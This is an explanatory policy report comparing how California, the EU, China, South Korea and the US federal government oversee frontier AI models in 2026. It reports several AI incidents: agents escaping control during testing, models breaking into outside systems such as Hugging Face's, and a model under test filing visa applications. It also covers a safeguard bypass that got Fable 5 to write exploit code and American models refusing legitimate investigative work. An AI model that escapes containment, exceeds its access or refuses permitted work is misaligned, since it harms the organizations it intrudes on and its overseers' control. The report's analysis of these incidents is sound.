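Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. These allegations are unproven. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

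The older laws may give Bonta more power than the new one. Under them, he doesn't have to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and he is asking for an order to stop the risky conduct, whereas the main remedy under SB 53 is a fine. Such an order could change how OpenAI tests its models before release. But a general law gives developers little guidance in advance. OpenAI won't learn what counted as adequate oversight in July 2026 until a court rules, possibly years later.

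Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI in June. Barmann reports that Uthmeier accused the company of releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. Blumenthal and Hawley had a similar suspicion about Meta in 2023.

### Can a company's own rules bind it?

A fair criticism of these laws is that a company has to follow only the rules it wrote for itself. The states decide which subjects the rules must cover, but leave the thresholds, tests and safeguards to the company. Stelling and colleagues gave many companies' safety frameworks low scores, which suggests that those companies have chosen badly. A company can also weaken a rule before it becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and a reason.

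Large developers write their own frameworks under these laws, but they can be penalized for breaking them. The New York and Illinois acts penalize a large developer that "fails to comply with its own" framework, and California's SB 53 works the same way. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, British lawmakers could only complain about a broken pledge. If a large developer did the same in California today with a new frontier model, it could be fined. Companies know far more about their models than legislators do, so rules they write themselves may fit the technology better and change faster.

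The reply describes the law correctly, but how much it matters depends on what the developer promised. Suppose Larkfield's framework commits it to keep Heron off the market until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards in 300 independent attempts. If Larkfield releases Heron after 50 attempts, the attorney general has a simple case. If the framework says only that Larkfield will "consider appropriate testing", there is hardly anything to enforce. Vague promises carry less legal risk, so the laws give developers a reason to promise less. Customers, investors and rival companies' frameworks may push developers to promise more, but no state sets a minimum for how strict a threshold has to be.

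The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports both sides. Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had no specific rule to cite. But OpenAI both wrote the rule and offered the interpretation that cleared it, and no regulator has publicly tested that interpretation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of SB 53's first year, emphasizes that how California handles such cases will matter elsewhere too.

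Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026. If companies replaced firm commitments with vague ones once breaking a promise could cost them money, the critics would be right about the incentive. If the commitments stayed firm or became more specific, enforceable promises would look more worthwhile, especially if a state also won a case against a company that broke one.

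## What do the European Union, China and South Korea require?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the risks from those models, and since August 2026 it can order a model off the market. China requires companies to get clearance from the internet regulator before they open a chatbot to the public, but the tests deal mostly with what the chatbot says. South Korea's law is similar to the EU's in outline but has far smaller penalties.

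### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets fairly light duties for all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and summarizing the training data. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with equivalent impact.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that a model can enter this group in two ways. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a capable model, even one below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

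*Article 52* requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so Larkfield, the imaginary developer, might have to give notice before it finishes training Heron. Larkfield could argue that Heron poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission would decide whether to accept that argument.

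*Article 55* then gives Larkfield four duties. It must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

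These are legal duties to test a model and reduce its risks, whereas the US state laws mostly require a developer to describe its own method and follow it. But the article doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed, though Meta declined and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

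Under that chapter, Larkfield would first write a safety framework. It would have to finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.

Larkfield would then identify Heron's risks. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. This requirement is useful because most companies' own frameworks do badly on looking for unknown risks.

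Larkfield must then set acceptance criteria that define measurable levels of risk, based at least on what the model can do, and include at least one level that Heron has not reached. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. If the risk is not acceptable by these criteria, Larkfield may not release Heron. This rule is close to the ban on high-risk releases that legislators in New York dropped and California's governor vetoed, but under the Code the company writes the criteria.

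Larkfield explains in a model report how it assessed and reduced the risks and why it decided to proceed. The report must reach the AI Office by the time Heron goes on the market. Larkfield can take up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version first, so the full report may arrive three weeks after the public starts using the model. If Heron is among Larkfield's most capable models on the market, Larkfield normally updates the report at least every six months.

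In the EU, the report goes to the regulator, and the public gets at most a summary. California requires a public report. The EU's approach lets a company be more candid about weak points but leaves outside researchers with less to check.

Outside evaluation was one of the more contested subjects. CSIS notes that the Act does not require it. The Code does, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip outside evaluators if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the full process. It can also skip them if it looked early and could not find qualified ones, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its assessment.

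The first exception is sensible for small updates, since there are not enough skilled evaluators to repeat every test. But developers release new versions every few weeks, many of them slightly more capable than the last, so the exception's scope depends largely on how the AI Office interprets "similar". The second exception could reward a company for offering terms that good evaluators won't accept.

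The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, has a five-day deadline.

Following the Code does not prove that a company has complied with the law. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that only an official European standard could create a legal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists yet for these models. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, also removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on companies that had not signed it. Signing still helps a company, because the Commission must take its commitments under the Code into account when setting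 a fine.

### What the AI Office can do

A model does not need the AI Office's approval before release. The Office can check it afterwards, with powers that go well beyond a US state's power to sue for a fine.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the company's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. A congressional committee could subpoena a company's test results, but it has no comparable way to rerun the tests.

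Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a company under Article 101 for ignoring one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, with $600 million in revenue, that is roughly $18 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. A fined company could ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

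A recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

The companies' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later. The Omnibus does not seem to have changed those powers, since the Commission's updated text marks no amendments to the four articles. In the first year, the AI Office relied on informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. It still prefers these dialogues and treats the formal powers as a fallback.

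### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

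These are some of the same subjects that US senators raised with OpenAI in 2024, but a company that ignores the Commission can be fined. Euractiv explained that only some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions, and that the requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright. Some early coverage made the safety inquiry sound larger than it was. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), for example, reported requests to dozens of companies after a series of incidents.

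The Commission's tone hardened in September, after more news about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Anthropic case concerns a model that got into the systems of three outside organizations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

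By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These further questions also covered reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor, a concern Senator Blumenthal had raised with OpenAI in September.

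As of early December, the Commission does not seem to have used its powers to evaluate, restrict or recall a frontier model, or to have fined a developer over safety. It has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether it will use them. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to make sure it does. They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own reports, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

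### Does the Act cover a model during testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defense. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers told Constantin that this means the Act does not cover testing. If they are right, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to assess the internal research model involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

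There are two arguments on the other side. First, Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if nothing before release counted. A company could answer that the phrase covers only models it later sells, and that is probably the more natural reading of the two provisions together. Second, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the duties can apply to a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that wrote much of the code for a public chatbot might qualify, but one that a company only tested probably would not.

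The breach also involved models that OpenAI had already released or was about to release, for which the exemption gives less protection. Euractiv's coverage indicates that OpenAI reported the breach to the EU under the AI Act, but a company may report an incident as a precaution without conceding that it had to. A court may eventually have to decide. Until then, the Commission can ask how a company contains its models during tests, as it did in its first requests, but it may not be able to penalize the company for an unsatisfactory answer.

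### China's filing system

China regulates the service that people use more than the model behind it. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this covers almost any public chatbot. A company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China is exempt.

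The company applies through the CAC's office in its province. It submits its security assessment, user agreement, rules for labeling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials can test the service themselves before the application goes to the national office. This process is called filing, but it works much like a license because a company can't lawfully open the service without completing it. A company that only builds an app on an already filed model can use a shorter local registration. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full filing, 238 of them that year.

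A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 risks to test for, in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government or harm national unity. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

Unlike the EU and the US states, China has pass marks:

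- The tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- On a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%.
- On another bank of at least 500 questions that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%.

The last test is worth copying elsewhere because it keeps a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. The standard also has rules for training data, including a manual check of at least 4,000 samples.

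None of these pass marks measures how much a model would help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Larkfield could pass with a model that US legislators would consider very dangerous and fail with a harmless one that discussed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The system protects political control as well as users, and the EU and US laws have no equivalent to its political tests. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese authorities issued in September 2025, does discuss loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but it is guidance and sets no condition for release.

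China has shown that a government can review hundreds of AI services before they launch. This is weaker evidence that a government could review them for catastrophic risk. An official can read 1,000 answers and decide which ones break the rules, but a model's low score on a hacking test may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

### South Korea's framework act

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on January 22, 2026, together with a decree that fills in many of its details. The Act's main safety duty applies to AI systems that were trained using at least 10^26 operations, roughly the threshold in the US state laws, and that meet further conditions in the decree. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout such a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

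The act also sets duties for "high-impact" AI, a category defined by a system's use in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loans. If a Korean bank used Heron to screen loan applicants, the act would require a risk management plan, human oversight and a way to explain the results, even if Heron were far below the computing threshold.

Schwab and colleagues found that the Korean act refers to broad concerns, including critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but names no catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. Companies therefore have more freedom than under the EU Code to decide which disasters to assess.

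The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. But the maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act could still have some effect, because Korean customers and government buyers may care whether a company complies.

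### How rare binding duties are

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar rules in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, Britain, India, Brazil and Kenya. They read the legal texts as they stood at the end of July 2026. The study did not cover the United States or China.

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had at least one provision on assessing systemic risk, but only South Korea, Brazil, Australia and the EU had put one into binding law. Brazil's binding rules apply to courts and to people who distribute synthetic campaign material, and Australia's apply to internet services. So only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide duties on the companies that provide the models. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria had drafted such duties but not passed them.

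Tests were even less often compulsory. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI, six were in binding law. Ninety provisions allowed or required companies and agencies to assess themselves, and 30 allowed an independent outsider to assess them. Most provisions specified a kind of test but not a passing result. Eleven jurisdictions had a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings.

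The study is inconsistent about South Korea. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU places model developers under a binding duty to evaluate, but a later section counts Article 30 of the Korean act as such a duty. The abstract is closer to the text of Article 30, which tells companies with high-impact AI to "endeavor" to get their systems verified or certified.

The counts make the EU look more complete because the researchers built their categories partly from its law. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions don't describe the world as a whole, and they studied only the texts, not how anyone applies them. Their Japanese interviewee said that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so some rules that look weakest on paper may not be weak in practice. These limitations affect the percentages more than the main finding, which rests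 on a handful of laws that anyone can read.

### One model in three places

Suppose Larkfield wants to release Heron as a public chatbot in the EU, China and South Korea. Training Heron took slightly more than 10^26 operations, and the model meets the Korean decree's other conditions. Larkfield has signed the EU Code and would work through a local company in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models.

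| | European Union | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due before release | Notice to the Commission, tests, risk assessment and safeguards; model report by release day, or an interim one | Security assessment and a completed filing | Risk assessment and mitigation, as part of a duty that covers the system's whole life |
| Main concern | Large-scale harm, from weapons to manipulation | Political content, unlawful content and users' rights | Safety, fundamental rights and critical services |
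| Who sees the assessment | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Provincial and national internet regulators | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Who can refuse the release | Larkfield, under its own criteria | The internet regulator | Larkfield |
| What the authorities can do later | Test, restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Order changes or suspend the service | Order Larkfield to stop or correct a violation |
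| Largest fine for Larkfield | About $18 million | Depends on which other law it broke | About $20,000 |

If Larkfield used Heron only for its own AI research, much of the table would no longer apply. China would require no filing, the Korean duties would probably not apply because nobody outside the company would use the system, and Larkfield could rely on the research exemption in the EU. California would still require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, even though its law is weaker than the EU's in most other ways.

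## How has the US government reviewed models without a statute?

No federal law requires a company to show an AI model to the government before release, but in 2026 the Trump administration reviewed frontier models through testing agreements, an executive order and requests from senior officials. It also once used an export control that made two models unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks. Critics call the result a licensing system, which the White House denies.

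### Testing by agreement

Anthropic voluntarily limited access to Mythos Preview to vetted organizations in April, but the model's abilities prompted the government's worries about AI hacking, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

On May 5 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and had since renegotiated them to suit the new administration.

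Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers often give it copies with the safeguards reduced or removed, experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models that were still unreleased. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a release. If CAISI found that Larkfield's imaginary model Heron could attack a power grid, it could warn Larkfield and the rest of the government, but it couldn't block Heron's release.

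### The June 2 order

President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create classified benchmarks for the hacking abilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarks would include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, Larkfield could ask the government whether Heron was covered. If it was, Larkfield could give the government access for up to 30 days before letting other trusted partners use the model, and the government and Larkfield would choose those partners together.

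Because the 30 days come before the release to partners, the public could wait considerably longer. Officials and companies had argued over the length of the period. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also sets no penalty for companies that don't participate. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that these companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

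The order covers fewer dangers than the state laws or the EU's code. It would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Because the benchmarks are classified, a company might learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning exactly where the threshold was.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anyone could use Fable, but only vetted partners could use Mythos, as with the later 5.1 versions. On June 12, the government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut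 off both models for everyone.

The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the basis was most likely a 2018 export control act, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such "is-informed" letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concern dealings with particular customers, whereas this directive covered every foreign national.

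US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but it is much less clear that letting someone use a chatbot counts. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which is understandable because a willful violation of the act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the bypass added very little to what attackers could already do. Anthropic has the most to gain from this evidence, but the government does not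 seem to have published any analysis that contradicts it.

To restore access to the models, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed some access to Mythos 5 to resume, citing "significant progress" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Commerce lifted the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick tied the decision to promises from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security problems proactively. Anthropic also published commitments to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power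 for the testing.

Testing before release had not prevented any of this. The US government and others had helped Anthropic try to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The dispute was about how serious a bypass must be to justify recalling a model, and there was no agreed scale for judging that. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all releases, because every developer's safeguards have them. That argument is self-serving but hard to fault, because even 300 clean trials can prove little about a safeguard. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it.

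Anthropic objected more to the procedure than to the government's power to block unsafe releases. It wrote that the government should have that power, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

### OpenAI's two-week wait

Less than two weeks after the directive, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The offices were the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its unnamed source said the offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

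OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company's participation, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The limit applied to all three versions of the model, including the small, cheap Luna. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from many people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

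CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not say what they were, so outsiders can't judge whether the wait made the model safer. Altman also said government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

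OpenAI and the White House gave conflicting accounts of how the wait ended. OpenAI said that it had received a green light from the government's leadership. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). But two weeks earlier, an unnamed source had told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

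Officials delayed a release just by asking, which no letter from members of Congress is known to have done.

### A license in all but name?

The fullest case that the administration now licenses models is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. It argues that officials decide what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them, all without explicit authority from Congress. In its view, the government's steps together created a license, though no single step did, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic in June and can guess the consequences of refusing a request.

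The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits. Officials could quietly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other, or delay one company's model while letting a rival's go ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened, but it would be hard to find out when the rules are unpublished. Reporters had complained about the missing rules in June, when Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

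The administration says that meetings and tests are voluntary and that the June 2 order rules out mandatory licensing. The order's text only partly supports this. Its disclaimer about licensing covers only what that one section authorizes. It doesn't forbid agencies to use other powers, and a later clause preserves their existing legal authority. Commerce could therefore issue its directive against Anthropic under export law ten days later without violating the order. For the same reason, the Center for American Progress goes too far when it calls the directive a "stark contradiction" of the order, although the directive is certainly hard to reconcile with the order's promise not to burden the industry.

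"Licensing" also makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. A license applicant can usually read the criteria, expect a written decision and appeal it. Anthropic got a directive that took effect at once and gave no specific details of the security concern. A true licensing law would also make every developer wait for approval, but no rule yet stops Larkfield from releasing Heron without asking anyone.

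### Five senators and an unpublished framework

On August 3, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, wrote to six senior officials, among them Lutnick and the White House chief of staff. Their letter, released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), accepts that the administration may have been responding to real dangers. Its nine questions are largely about the protections that a licensing law would normally provide:

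- What public process and standards decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict?
- Which laws does the administration rely on, and will it use export controls against foreigners inside the United States?
- Which agencies and officials evaluate the risk and make the decision?
- Can independent experts take part in the benchmarking?
- How can a company present evidence, fix the problem or appeal?
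- How will officials tell an isolated bypass from an unacceptable risk, and treat similar models alike?
- What legal authority do they have for the changes they ask companies to make, and how do they record them?
- How will they avoid cutting off customers, allies and foreign employees who pose no risk?
- Could the restrictions push customers toward Chinese models?

Altman's remark about the "many changes" to GPT-5.6 makes the question about requested changes especially relevant. If officials ask for a change when they could impose an export control instead, the company may comply without a recorded formal demand that a court or Congress could review.

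The senators' worry about China is plausible, but their evidence is weak. They note that the shares of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the June directive, but a share price can rise for many reasons. They also note that the company OpenAI's models broke into in July relied on a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused too much of the work. Those refusals result from strict safeguards, which official pressure may increase but developers also choose themselves.

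They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also argued that a lasting process would need a statute, and bills to create one were already before Congress.

The 60 days in the June order had just run out when the senators wrote. The next day, the Office of the National Cyber Director was due to show AI companies a draft of the voluntary framework, SiliconANGLE reported, citing The Information. The administration finalized the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Companies may therefore know how to submit a model, what the government tests and what happens after a bad result, but their customers and competitors do not. Secrecy makes sense for test questions that would help an attacker, but it is much harder to justify for deadlines, appeals and the names of the officials in charge.

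### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on September 29, after a meeting with Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers in the accord: technical controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the controls should track a model's abilities and alignment and keep it from hacking into other systems. The accord thus deals with dangers inside the companies, such as the Hugging Face breach, that a review of hacking skills before release could miss. But it covers what companies should do and leaves open most of the senators' questions about the government's own conduct.

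In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path toward self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The administration has a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up. It formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). By then it had taken its first "action", after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

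The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force's leaders met the six companies, with xAI now appearing under the name of its parent, SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| By | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
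| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company could meet the accord's auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The accord sets no date for the auditor to finish, and companies need only "aim" for the board meeting. Illinois will require audits from 2028, with stricter rules on independence and publication. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in accreditation, but the question is fair because the accord names no body to check them.

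There is no announced penalty for missing a deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding". Trump called it "morally binding" in September, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. A company that had no auditor on January 1 would face bad publicity and probably a call from the task force.

Other laws could apply in some cases. If Larkfield had signed and then falsely told the public it had hired an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could treat that as deception. If Larkfield had copied the promise into its safety framework under California's SB 53, the state could penalize it for breaking its own rules. Neither would work against a company that openly admitted it was late and had never put the promise in its framework.

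### How voluntary is it?

A company can be unable to safely refuse a government request even when no law requires it to agree. The administration's steps differ a good deal in whether the law requires companies to agree and in how safely they can refuse.

| Step | Could the company legally refuse? | What refusing might cost |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreement | Yes | Goodwill; no stated penalty |
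| Early access under the June 2 order | Yes | Some government contracts and early access to federal cybersecurity resources |
| June 12 directive to Anthropic | No, short of a legal challenge | Fines or prosecution |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Yes | Perhaps a directive like Anthropic's |
| Joint Commitment deadlines | Yes | Bad publicity and more pressure from officials |

The GPT-5.6 case is the hardest to classify. Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch and was changing it at the government's request, so the request clearly made a difference. Fear of an export control is one reasonable explanation, since OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose two products overnight. But OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models, and it may also have accepted a short delay to keep good relations with a government that was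 still writing its rules. Nobody outside the company can say how much each reason counted. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but refusing would have been a serious risk.

The government also puts pressure on developers through its contracts. In February, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The two had been negotiating over the use of Anthropic's AI on classified systems. The dispute showed other developers that this administration will use its purchasing power against an American AI company, although it was not about releasing models. Just Security noted that it also led some people to suspect that officials had singled out Anthropic again in June. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that suspicion a little, because it shows that officials were worried about a rival's model too. Still, officials treated the two companies differently, making a request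 to OpenAI before its launch but issuing an order to Anthropic after its model was out.

Export controls are a poor substitute for a power to review models. They apply to foreigners' access, yet an order aimed at foreign users also shut out American hospitals and banks. They offer little protection against a model that escapes during a test in California, which was the danger in July. They also put more pressure on developers that have many foreign customers and engineers, or that hope to sell to the Pentagon, because those developers have more to lose from such an order. If Larkfield were in neither position, it could refuse the same request with much less fear, even if Heron were the more dangerous model.

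## What would the bills before Congress require?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to assess or test a frontier model before release, but its members had proposed several. Some would require little more than California already does. One would keep a model off the market until a federal regulator approved it, and another would put government testers inside the companies.

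The proposals became much stricter in six months. In June, the leading House draft would have offered developers voluntary federal testing and suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In December, members of Congress had three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

### The Energy Department as tester

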